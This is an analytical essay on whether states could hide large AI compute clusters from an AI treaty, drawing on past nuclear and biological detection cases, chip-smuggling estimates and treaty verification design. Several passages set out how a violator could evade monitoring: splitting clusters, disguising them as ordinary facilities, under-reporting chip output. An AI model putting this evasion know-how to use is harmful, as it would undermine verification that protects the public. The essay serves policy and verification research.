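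The error is instructive because so many kinds of secret evidence supported it. According to Tenet, analysts had intercepts of Iraqis worrying about cover stories, and satellite images of what they took to be shipments leaving ammunition sites. The images finally persuaded them that Iraq was making chemical weapons again. A foreign service passed on reports of chemical weapons stockpiles from a source with direct access to Hussein. Analysts had also missed a notice that another of their sources was unreliable and had invented some of what he said. Civilians had none of this material, so they could not have checked it.

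Tenet asked whether having missed Iraq's progress before 1991 had led the agencies to overestimate it in 2002. He did not answer, but it is plausible. An agency that has recently missed something will treat weaker signs as proof, so it will find more real sites and accuse more innocent ones. Iraq also had an unusual history of lying about its weapons, so its concealment looked like evidence that it had weapons to hide. A state that hides an ordinary military data center for the usual military reasons could raise the same suspicion.

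### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons work into a large secret programme in the early 1970s, around the time it signed the treaty banning such weapons. Much of the work took place in institutes that appeared to be doing civilian research, so foreign governments could see the buildings without learning what went on inside. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk raised Western suspicions, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat.

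Proof came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme much larger than Western governments had thought. Ken Alibek, a senior official in it, reached the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed. The British government therefore had proof about three years before the public did, but at least 15 years after the work began. Of the cases in the table, this one most resembles a cluster that a state passes off as something else, and its concealment lasted the longest.

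### The Chinese silo fields

In 2021, civilians were the first to publicly reveal one of the largest military construction projects of recent decades. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists describes how in *Eyes in the Sky* (2026), an article published by the Carnegie Corporation. According to Korda, his colleague Hans Kristensen came across a short Chinese state media video of a military exercise and matched features in it to commercial satellite images. This led him to a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres, where new types of silo were under construction beneath inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter.

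Korda explains that the domes served to protect the silos from desert weather and to hide them from people studying satellite images, but they turned out to be very easy to recognise. Korda and other researchers searched northern China for more domes and within a month had identified three further fields with room for 320 silos, more than double the number Russia operates.

The discovery of China's missile silos is the best evidence in the record for what civilian researchers can find. China is a closed state that had announced nothing and had made some effort to conceal the sites. Once the researchers knew what the domes covering the silos looked like from above, they could search a vast region without knowing the locations in advance, and what they found changed most outsiders' view of China's nuclear plans. But the first step depended on a video that the Chinese state had released. China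 was also under no treaty limit on silos, and it spread hundreds of identical sites across open desert, which suggests it was not determined to keep them secret.

The American government may already have known about the fields. Korda writes that US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, "quickly validated" the discoveries. After the second field became public in July 2021, the command posted on Twitter that the public had now twice discovered what the command had been saying all along about the growing threat. Its commander had warned in general terms that China was expanding its nuclear forces fast, but the command did not publish any document showing that it had located the fields beforehand.

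The agencies may have confirmed the silos quickly because they had been watching the fields and kept quiet, or because they checked the researchers' published coordinates against their own images. The first explanation seems more likely, because Chinese missile forces have long been a priority for American satellites and 320 construction sites in a desert are hard to overlook. If it is right, the episode mostly shows who was willing to talk about the silos and is weak evidence of who could find them. If the second is right, civilians beat the best-equipped intelligence system in the world at a task that matters to it. The second explanation is possible, given Pierson's complaint that American agencies treat open sources as a supplement, but one case that also fits the first explanation can't support it.

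### Leads, delays and informants

Where dates are known, governments usually knew first, but often by less than a year. The lead was about eight months at Natanz, a few months at Al Kibar, at least eight months at Fordow and about three years for the Soviet programme. These leads also depend on when someone disclosed the site, so a long one can reflect either good detection or good secrecy. The American lead at Fordow ended in September 2009 because Iran wrote its letter, and officials had already planned to disclose the site early in any talks with Iran. Had Iran abandoned the tunnel in 2008, the public might never have heard of it, and this detection would be missing from the table.

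The time between the start of construction and discovery is a better measure of detection. American analysts seem to have suspected Natanz within a year, while Syria's disguised reactor took about six years to identify. Iraq's programme remained largely unknown for most of a decade, and the Soviet institutes stayed secret for longer. Natanz was probably suspected quickly because its construction was conspicuous; Lewis describes Iran digging two enormous holes there. With so few cases, though, better satellites or the recruitment of Tinner could also explain the speed.

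Images alone were rarely enough to establish what a site was for. At Fordow and Al Kibar, analysts had seen construction but needed evidence from inside before they were sure. Human sources supplied proof of the Soviet programme and probably helped uncover those of Khan's customers. Baker finds that in Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA investigated undeclared sites mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. Iraq is the only other state on Baker's list, and inspectors had special powers there. The IAEA's routine procedures did not provide the first lead in any of the four. Almost all of these cases were in states that had not accepted the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to more places.

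States can discover a hidden weapons program years after it starts but before it produces many weapons. According to Baker's account of official statements, the United States accused Russia of violating a 1987 treaty about five years after Russia began developing a missile the treaty banned. Testing seems to have continued for another two years. Five years after the accusation, American officials said Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, under a fifteenth of the Soviet number before the treaty. Baker also notes that no state has acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although North Korea did so after leaving it. Judged by whether anyone found the site before it produced a weapon, the record is better than the delays suggest.

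### The sites missing from the table

The table cannot include facilities that nobody ever found, so it is bound to overstate the success rate. Baker accepts this but gives two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain. Nuclear weapons deter enemies and bring prestige only if others know about them, and of the ten states that have built them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. New leaders also expose what their predecessors hid, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil and South Africa. A state that secretly trained a forbidden AI model would have less reason to announce it.

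Agencies' claims to have known earlier can also make states look better at detection than they were. Officials have an interest in looking well informed, and can decline to give proof by saying it would expose their sources. Independent witnesses sometimes support these claims. In a talk published by the Washington Institute, an inspections specialist said that intelligence agencies had known of some secret Iranian sites long before August 2002. But this specialist didn't work for those agencies and presumably relied on people who did.

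A fairer sample would contain only programmes that came to light for reasons other than foreign spying, so that a programme's inclusion would not depend on the spies having succeeded. Three of the cases roughly qualify. War exposed Iraq's enrichment programme, which foreign governments had largely missed. Libya renounced its programme, which the CIA says it had followed for years, although that knowledge may have encouraged Libya to give it up. North Korea put the Yongbyon hall on display, and it is unclear whether Washington had already located it. States had therefore found one or two of the three, depending on the answer for North Korea. If the three were independent draws from the same population, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of detection would be 1% to 91% with one success and 9% to 99% with two.

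This is why the historical cases do not yield a usable figure for *s*, a state's chance of finding a hidden site. Baker gives none, explaining that detection is hard to quantify when it relies heavily on espionage and other unsystematic methods. The IAEA's published standard of 90% is for the chance of noticing that a state has diverted the most sensitive material from a *declared* facility, where inspectors can count and weigh what is there, so it is not an estimate of *s*.

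The record of the Additional Protocol, the strongest nuclear inspection system, is no more help. Baker found no known major failure where the protocol is in force, but also no known attempt to build or run a secret enrichment or similar plant under it. Even with the extra access the protocol provides, the IAEA is slow to rule out hidden activity. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Discovering one hidden facility can also raise doubts about others, as when the IAEA wrote that Iran's declaration of Fordow had reduced its confidence that the country had no other nuclear facilities under construction.

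## Is an AI cluster easier to hide than a nuclear plant?

How far the record of hidden weapons plants applies to AI depends on how the physical signs compare, and they differ a great deal.

| Sign | Uranium enrichment plant | Large AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Modest | As much as a city, at the largest sites |
| Heat | Little | Nearly all the electricity, turned into heat that has to leave the building |
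| Workforce | Small enough to vet | Thousands of builders from several companies |
| Key equipment | Centrifuges, which a determined state can make or buy in parts | AI chips, which only a few factories can make |
| Trace unique to the activity | Uranium particles | None |
| Lawful lookalikes | Few in the world | Thousands of ordinary data centers |

A big cluster is easier to notice than a centrifuge plant. Iran built halls for about 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain at Fordow, and centrifuges need little power.

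An AI cluster is harder to recognise as a violation than an enrichment plant. Enrichment leaves uranium particles that hardly any innocent activity would leave, which is presumably why Iran renovated part of its Tehran workshop and delayed sampling there. If a state removed its chips the night before an inspection, inspectors would find a hall with a lot of cooling equipment, which many lawful businesses also have.

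### The argument from scale

Epoch AI gives several reasons, besides the outdoor cooling equipment, why a gigawatt site is hard to keep secret. About 3,000 people were working at the Abilene site in July 2025, and a project of that size involves several organisations, so vetting everyone is difficult. Few countries can supply enough power, and even those may struggle to deliver gigawatts to one small region.

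This argument is convincing for a builder that wants a gigawatt in one place within about two years. Still, the Manhattan Project, Epoch AI's comparison, employed far more people than Abilene and kept its factories secret from Germany, though not from Soviet spies. Satellites have since made it very unlikely that anyone could build a plant that large without foreign governments noticing, but a government can still lie about what it is for.

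A violator may not need a gigawatt. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run in 2027 would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A state matching that in secret would need well over a gigawatt, but a state whose rivals had all stopped under a treaty would only have to exceed the treaty's limit. The proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* set strict limits on training runs, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If an H100 manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 5,000 of them would pass the lowest limit in six days but would need about 16 years to reach the highest. With 100,000 chips, reaching the highest limit would take nine or ten months. A state could therefore break a strict treaty with a much smaller cluster than it would need to break a loose one, leaving much less for satellites to see.

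### A gigawatt, a hundred megawatts and ten

The number of chips a given amount of power can run depends on the type of chip. Scher and Thiergart put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each. Epoch AI's estimates for Microsoft's Fairwater project, 3.3 GW for about 5 million H100-equivalents, imply about 0.66 kW per H100-equivalent, because newer chips do more work per watt. Huawei's Horinger campus works out to roughly 2.1 kW. The table applies all three ratios and scales down Epoch AI's figures for what 30 GW would mean to each country.

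| | 1 GW | 100 MW | 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency | 480,000 | 48,000 | 4,800 |
| H100-equivalents using H100s | 830,000 | 83,000 | 8,300 |
| H100-equivalents at Fairwater's efficiency | 1.5 million | 150,000 | 15,000 |
| Share of US power | 0.17% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| Share of Chinese power | 0.08% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Share of British power | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
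| Signs if nobody hides it | Cooling around every building, a power plant or major grid connection, thousands of workers | Rows of cooling units, generators, usually a substation | Cooling towers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| Hiding it, according to *How to Catch a GPU* | Not assessed | Difficult, but not out of the question | Possible |

National electricity figures are nearly useless for finding a cluster in the United States or China. Even a gigawatt is less than a fifth of one percent of either country's power, and a warm week or a new smelter could easily add that much. Local figures are far more informative. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects that sending inspectors to a building with unusually high power use should be straightforward, and that states will share electricity data more readily than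 other intelligence. But this depends on accurate utility records, and a state hiding its own cluster may own the utility that keeps them.

Burying a cluster hides it from cameras, but it still needs power and gives off heat, so burial works much better at 10 MW than at 1 GW. Disguise removes none of the signs but gives them an innocent explanation. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that a steady load of 10 MW could come from a paper mill, a chemical plant, a chip factory or a large hospital campus.

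AI clusters that draw less than 10 MW are harder to detect, even when nobody is trying to hide them. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW, and between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers worldwide are that size or larger. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with cooling units that look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

### Splitting a cluster up

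A state could train one model across many small sites linked by a network. Scher and Thiergart describe replacing one site of 100,000 H100s with 20 data centers of 5,000 each. Each data center would draw about as much power as 5,500 American homes. They suppose, for illustration, that the split might add 30% to the cost, which a government could easily afford.

Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centers. Public estimates suggest that the first large Gemini model used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips. But Google used its own very fast network. When Scher and Thiergart were writing in 2024, the evidence for training over slow links came mostly from small academic experiments. Epoch AI expected companies to keep using single sites until about late 2027 because those sites were growing fast enough, but a company under no treaty has no reason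 to pay to spread its chips across sites.

Splitting a cluster across sites also gives a searcher more chances to find one. If one large site has a 50% chance of discovery, 20 small sites are less likely to be exposed only if each has less than a 3.4% chance, because 1 − (1 − 0.034)^20 is about 50%. That assumes discoveries are independent, which favours the violator. The sites would share a network, suppliers and staff, so one find would probably lead to others. A 5,000-chip site could be obscure enough to stay below 3.4% in a country with thousands of ordinary data centers, but it is not obvious that it would.

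Baker and colleagues warn of another kind of splitting, in which a state combines a modest undeclared cluster with modest misuse of its declared ones, so that neither exceeds the limit alone. They suggest halving the threshold for each part. This makes the treaty safer, but it also makes the search harder because inspectors have to find sites half as big.

The cluster size worth detecting also shrinks over time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year, while the work chips do per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. If both trends held, a run that needed 100 MW would need about 21 MW a year later and 4 MW the year after that. A violator cut off from new chips would benefit only from better algorithms, but would still need just 11 MW or so after two years. Baker and colleagues accept that no inspection system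 can keep a fixed level of AI ability out of reach indefinitely, and see verification as a way to watch the frontier while others prepare defences.

People may be easier to trace than small buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that agencies first list the individuals and organisations likely to do forbidden research, then use informants, intercepts and financial records, including payments for rented chips and signs of hiring. A cluster split across 20 sites still needs researchers who know how to train a frontier model, and few people do. Tracing people may also become less useful as AI takes over more of the research.

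### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should track chips rather than hunt for secret data centers, partly because they doubt that inspectors could find small sites. They also argue that chips are closer to what a treaty would regulate. A rule covering every data center above 5 MW would send inspectors into hundreds or thousands of buildings, most of which would contain no AI chips and some of which run classified government networks. Their third reason is that the chip supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 factories to watch. They would still monitor construction, and they think looking for data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where builders are less likely to deceive anyone.

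*How to Catch a GPU* says that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory, and one makes the machines that print the finest circuits. It considers a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even a government's classified programme probably got its chips through traceable channels at some stage.

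The check is a subtraction:

missing chips = chips made − chips in known places − chips broken or scrapped

An outsider can detect missing chips without satellite imagery by comparing a company's imports with the chips found at its sites. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 had the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, enough for a large cluster. The comparison doesn't show where they were or whether they were in use, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them may have reached China.

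Worldwide, the answer depends on whether chips count as known when their owner is identified or only when their location is. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that analysts had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to named owners. It estimates that much of the other 4.5 million is traceable too, and takes the remainder, on the order of a million, as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. That ceiling looks too low, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. A government could order a well-known company to move some of its chips without changing the list of owners. Epoch AI's list of sites held only 5.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, so the public could not locate about 15 million.

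Subtracting large numbers also magnifies small errors, and a 1% error in the world total could hide a whole cluster. Chips that burn out add to the problem, since an unreported dead chip looks the same on paper as a stolen one. Production records also depend on factories reporting honestly. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had made about 904,000 H100-equivalents, based mainly on the companies' own reports. A state that planned to hold some chips back could start by under-reporting output.

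### What smuggling shows

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling since then is the best evidence of how many chips can go unrecorded. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved a median of about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

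Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China from both the export and import sides. For the export estimate, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations allege were missing or diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Megaspeed and a group of employees at the server maker Supermicro, account for about 90% of these. Epoch AI then scaled the total up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect roughly a quarter, and got a median of 530,000. The assumed detection share is the weakest part of this estimate. Epoch AI based it partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives its upper end as 80% in one place and 60% in another. For the import estimate, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales, which gave 700,000.

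Other estimates are similar. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method to estimate imports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Using only documents, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, which is far less than the $2.5 billion involved in the Supermicro case alone.

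These figures show that hundreds of thousands of chips went untracked despite export licences, company checks and prosecutions. One order on Epoch AI's list, for 2,400 chips, was big enough that Nvidia staff inspected the site. The interval is wide enough to contain six clusters of 200,000 H100-equivalents, so an inspector relying on this estimate could not rule out such a cluster.

Chip smuggling into China does not show that anyone has built a hidden cluster. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, so many of the chips are probably scattered among ordinary businesses. The smugglers were evading American law, and reselling the chips inside China is legal, so their customers had little reason to hide the chips from Beijing. If China joined an agreement, it could find and declare many of them. It could also withhold some, knowing that other governments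 had only an estimate to check its declaration against.

China's total is even harder to pin down. ChinaTalk added up every route by which Chinese companies get computing:

| Source | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
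| Rented or owned abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The largest item is computing outside China, which no satellite search of Chinese territory would find. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate of 2025 smuggling from 240,000 to 312,000. ChinaTalk calls the true figure "unknowable" within any tight range and hopes the American government secretly has a better estimate. It is even harder to observe what a rival has learned to do with the chips.

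### Modelling a covert project

The most detailed public model of a covert project is a supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centers that both sides audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario, says that most chips sit in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and customer records lead to most of the rest. The two governments find 98.5% of existing chips this way, and the plan assumes a cheating state has hidden the other 1.5%.

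The supplement's own estimate, which a reader quotes in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, is slightly lower. If the United States carried out the plan competently, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is so large because the scenario has about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, ten times the total at the end of 2025.

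In the model, a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because computing power drives progress and the project has so little. In one branch of the scenario, it has 500,000 H100-equivalents, while everyone else is using about 100 million for AI research.

The supplement's estimate of what a state could divert looks optimistic given the smuggling record. Epoch AI's median estimate of compute smuggled in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents, about 2.4% of the world's stock at the end of that year and well above the top of the supplement's interval. The two estimates aren't fully comparable, because prosecutors found out about some of that smuggling while the supplement includes only what escapes clear evidence, and Plan A assumes far stricter enforcement than export controls have had. But governments would have to enforce the rules considerably better than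 they have so far to keep diversion within that interval.

Readers have criticized the model from both sides. One argued that 1.5 million H100-equivalents is already enormous, because a single H100 roughly matches a human brain in computing power. The reply was that the figure does not yet account for later detection, and that the plan lets computing grow while holding back algorithms because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. The same reader asked a harder question, which was what would stop a secret team from rediscovering the algorithms everyone else had agreed not to develop.

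Another reader thought the danger overstated. This reader put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70% in a world that had already dismantled its chip industry, and expected hidden chips to wear out after about five years. If so, a project lasting a decade would have to replace its chips at least once, and each delivery would be another chance to catch it. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the scenario's team members disagreed about covert projects while writing it and remain substantially uncertain.

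The estimate that a hidden project would need a decade matters more to intelligence agencies than the exact number of chips it could hide. American analysts took about six years to work out what Syria was building at Al Kibar. Agencies that slow would still catch a ten-year project before it was finished, but would be years too late for a two-year one.

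## How would a treaty change what can be seen and proved?

No treaty currently requires states to tell others about large AI data centers. If an analyst found an unannounced one, a government that wanted to complain would have no rule to cite. If an agreement required states to declare their large clusters, the same discovery could be evidence of a violation. An agreement could also make sites easier to find, though mostly for governments.

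| Provision | Help to civilians | Help to states | How a cheating state could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | A lot, if the list is public | A lot | Leave a site off the list or understate its size |
| Ban on interfering with national technical means | Almost none | Large for states with satellites | Hide from the sensors without touching them |
| Ban on deliberate concealment | Some, since a site left in view is visible to everyone | Some | Call the disguise normal building practice |
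| Regular data exchange | Only if the parties publish it | Some | Send false figures or stop sending any |
| Whistleblower protection | Some, if it covers talking to journalists | A lot | Vet and watch the staff, and keep their families at home |
| Challenge inspections | None directly | A lot, with a good lead | Delay, refuse or move the chips first |

### The list

States have declared places more sensitive than data centers. Baker notes that nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

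Declarations are most useful for establishing what a building is for. At Horinger, analysts needed Huawei's own documents to show that the halls were for AI. If a treaty made states list every large data center, whatever its use, analysts could skip that question, because a large, powered building missing from the list would be enough reason to demand an explanation. A list of AI clusters alone would help less, since the state could say that an unlisted hall held a scientific supercomputer.

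*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would set a stricter limit, banning any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw roughly 20 kW, so no satellite would detect them. The rule would still be useful against large sites, because a state caught with 5,000 chips in an unlisted hall could not defend itself by arguing about how the chips were being used.

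A written limit also changes what an image can prove, as the permits did for the gas turbines in Memphis. The Federation of American Scientists concluded from Memphis and Ajman that nobody should rely only on permits, company publications and official timelines. A government's declaration would deserve the same suspicion, and outsiders could check it with the same kind of images.

The start date of the duty to declare matters a great deal. Iran's duty began so late that it could build at Natanz for about two years without declaring the site. An AI treaty that required a declaration only when the chips were installed would repeat that mistake. If the duty began when builders cleared the land, a state that hid a site like Horinger would be in breach more than a year before it finished the first building.

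### Rules against hiding

The model for protecting a rival's satellites is the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), which capped US and Soviet missile defences. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, which include satellites, and "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, arms control treaties from then through New START, the 2010 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, kept the ban on interference.

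A ban on concealment would make hiding an offence in itself. A state that moved its cooling equipment underground to defeat satellites would break the ban even if nobody could count its chips. But an accuser would have to prove the concealment was deliberate, and the 1972 treaty exempted "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". If an AI treaty had the same exemption, Chinese builders could keep putting substations indoors and Amazon could keep its building without visible fans. A state could also use a hard-to-read design for all its data centers before it signed, so that the exemption would cover it.

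The ban on interference covers only the parties' own means of verification. It would not have stopped Washington from asking American companies in 2026 to withhold images of the Middle East, because that request did not interfere with another state's satellites. Parties that buy their images would need a separate promise that no government will block commercial images of places a new treaty covers. The 1972 text also protects only monitoring consistent with international law, which fits satellites far better than spying or hacking. It therefore did little for the kinds of intelligence most likely to uncover a hidden cluster.

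Later treaties added regular data exchanges, in which each side reported the number, type and location of its weapons and the other checked the reports with satellites and inspections. These exchanges can stop while a treaty is still in force. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process a year after it invaded Ukraine, in a dispute that had little to do with counting missiles. New START expired in February 2026. A state that wanted to cheat on an AI agreement could likewise use an unrelated dispute as its reason to stop reporting, and the others would again have to rely on what they could observe from outside.

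### Insiders and inspectors

A treaty can make people more willing to talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes a whistleblower programme modelled on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper would also offer asylum to the whistleblower's family. Scher and Thiergart want reporting channels that work under intense state surveillance, and interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety. They think governments could set up both within a year.

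These measures raise the chance that any one insider comes forward. If they tripled the invented figure of one in 1,000 a year, a secret project with 200 people would have a 45% chance of a leak each year instead of 18%. The state running the project would try to push the figure back down, and could easily do so by keeping staff members' families at home. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests that leaders declare secret AI projects a serious offence, even when a superior has ordered them. A leader who had approved such a project could make the same declaration, but it might still trouble some of the staff.

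Inspections are the most direct way to find out what an ambiguous building is. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested one. Perhaps the threat alone keeps members honest, or perhaps governments are unwilling to accuse one another without proof they can show. The IAEA chose not to demand a special inspection in Syria, even after catching Syria in a false statement, which suggests that reluctance is at least part of the reason.

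The agreement proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in a party's territory. At that rate, inspecting all 1,009 buildings flagged by the hypothetical classifier would take about 50 years. Inspections would therefore be most useful to a state that already has a short list of suspect sites, which would most likely come from intelligence agencies. Civilians could not request an inspection, but a small state with no satellites could request one at coordinates published by a group like Epoch AI, even if no intelligence agency had shared its findings.

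### Finding it in time

Panda and McKeon describe the IAEA's core purpose as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. An AI treaty would have to define "timely" and "significant" for itself, and both are harder to define for AI than for nuclear material.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. He points out that a country that discovers a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied has "information, not a warning". Late discovery is less serious with missiles, because each one has to be built in a factory, whereas a trained model costs almost nothing to copy.

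The time available to detect a violation depends on the treaty's limit. A modest cluster could exceed the strictest proposed limit in days, faster than any inspection system would react, while a large one would need most of a year to exceed the loosest. Daley recommends continuous monitoring during training, a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, and consequences that escalate from extra inspections to loss of market access. Continuous monitoring needs equipment at the cluster, so it works only for clusters that a state has declared. Other states would have to detect an undeclared cluster before training begins, from its construction, missing chips or the people involved.

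Parties also have to decide how large a breach must be to matter. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley points out that no seismologist had produced either. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests. Negotiators on AI would have to settle how large an undeclared run they must be able to catch, how quickly and with what probability. Technical work can only narrow the range of sensible answers.

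### Evidence others can check

A government that has found a violation may still have to convince allies whose sanctions it needs. How hard this is depends partly on the type of agreement. Panda and McKeon complain that writers on AI conflate the IAEA's system, in which an international body checks that a country's civilian programme is civilian, with arms control treaties, in which the parties judge each other. Washington mainly has to convince itself if only two states have signed, but with a hundred signatories it has to convince people who may not trust it.

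Secret intelligence often fails to persuade that audience. The United States was right about Fordow and wrong about Iraq, and in neither case could outsiders check the secret evidence at the time. But publishing proof of cheating may weaken other states' reasons to comply, or damage the publishing state's ability to catch the next cheat, for instance by exposing its source. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites work by Carnegie and Carson on this dilemma.

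Anyone can check open evidence, so a sceptical government can buy the same satellite image and count the cooling fans itself. The IAEA has used open evidence for years. It systematically collects published scientific papers, and it used commercial satellite images to challenge Iran's dates for Fordow's construction. Iran could dispute what the images meant, but it could not dismiss them as secret CIA evidence.

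The IAEA still needs tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared sites, and at Natanz it apparently followed one up with commercial satellite images. A government that passes on such a tip doesn't have to reveal how it knew, because others can buy the images that back it up. Following up tips may be the best use of open sources under a treaty, and it doesn't require civilians to be good at finding hidden sites themselves.

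A satellite image of an undeclared hall can justify an inspection but can't replace one. An accused government could also object that an American company had selected or altered the images. Images from suppliers in different countries would partly answer this objection, as would the free Sentinel-2 archive, which could at least show when the land was cleared.

Some accusations are better made in private, and the 1972 treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission where the two sides could raise ambiguous situations and volunteer information to settle them. A state with a secret source might share part of what it knew with the other side and keep the rest back, but that would do little to persuade anyone outside the commission.

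### Access that reassures also exposes

Letting inspectors in everywhere could help settle cases that open evidence and satellites can't, but states rarely agree to it. Coe and Vaynman explain that an agreement has to be transparent enough for each side to see that the other is complying, and secure enough that the access doesn't give away a military advantage. Inspectors who confirm that a base has no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

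They set this out in a model with one state that might arm and one that watches. In each period the first state can secretly invest in weapons at a cost *k*, with a chance λ of success. If the investment hasn't succeeded, the watching state notices it with probability τ. *S* is what the two states together gain from the deal compared with the arms race or conflict that would follow its collapse. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if caught and punished, and δ is the weight that both states give to the next period. A deal without inspections can hold only if

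δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The left side is the most the cheater can lose, which is the whole benefit of the deal multiplied by the chance that the deal collapses. It collapses if the watching state notices the investment, or if the weapon succeeds and everybody sees it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost is negligible and the chance of success is 10% a period. To deter cheating, the watcher then needs an 11% chance of noticing if the weapon is worth twice as much to the cheater as the deal is to both sides together, 44% if it is worth five times as much, and 100% if it is worth ten times as much.

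If outside monitoring falls short, the watched state can raise τ by opening up. But opening up also improves the watcher's position in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point the watcher would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. No deal is possible when reassurance requires more openness than is safe for the watched state.

Coe and Vaynman test this on several cases. Between the world wars the great powers managed to limit only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s mainly because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow him, not because he had much left to hide. A state's refusal to open a building would therefore be weak evidence of a hidden AI cluster,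 because the building might hold intelligence work that the state would refuse to show anyone.

Two of their assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that monitoring may miss a violation but never leads to a false accusation, which leaves out errors like the one over Iraq in 2002. The second is that everyone knows at once when a weapon succeeds. A state that secretly trained a powerful model could keep quiet about it, so a deal would probably need more monitoring.

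Their theory suggests that governments will find it easiest to limit what rivals can already see, and the largest AI clusters nearly fit that description. Daley places AI computing uneasily between missile silos, which are big, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, and biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a biological weapon. A large cluster is conspicuous, but it may serve commercial customers, permitted research and the military at once. A monitor checking a single training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing and where its bottlenecks lie.

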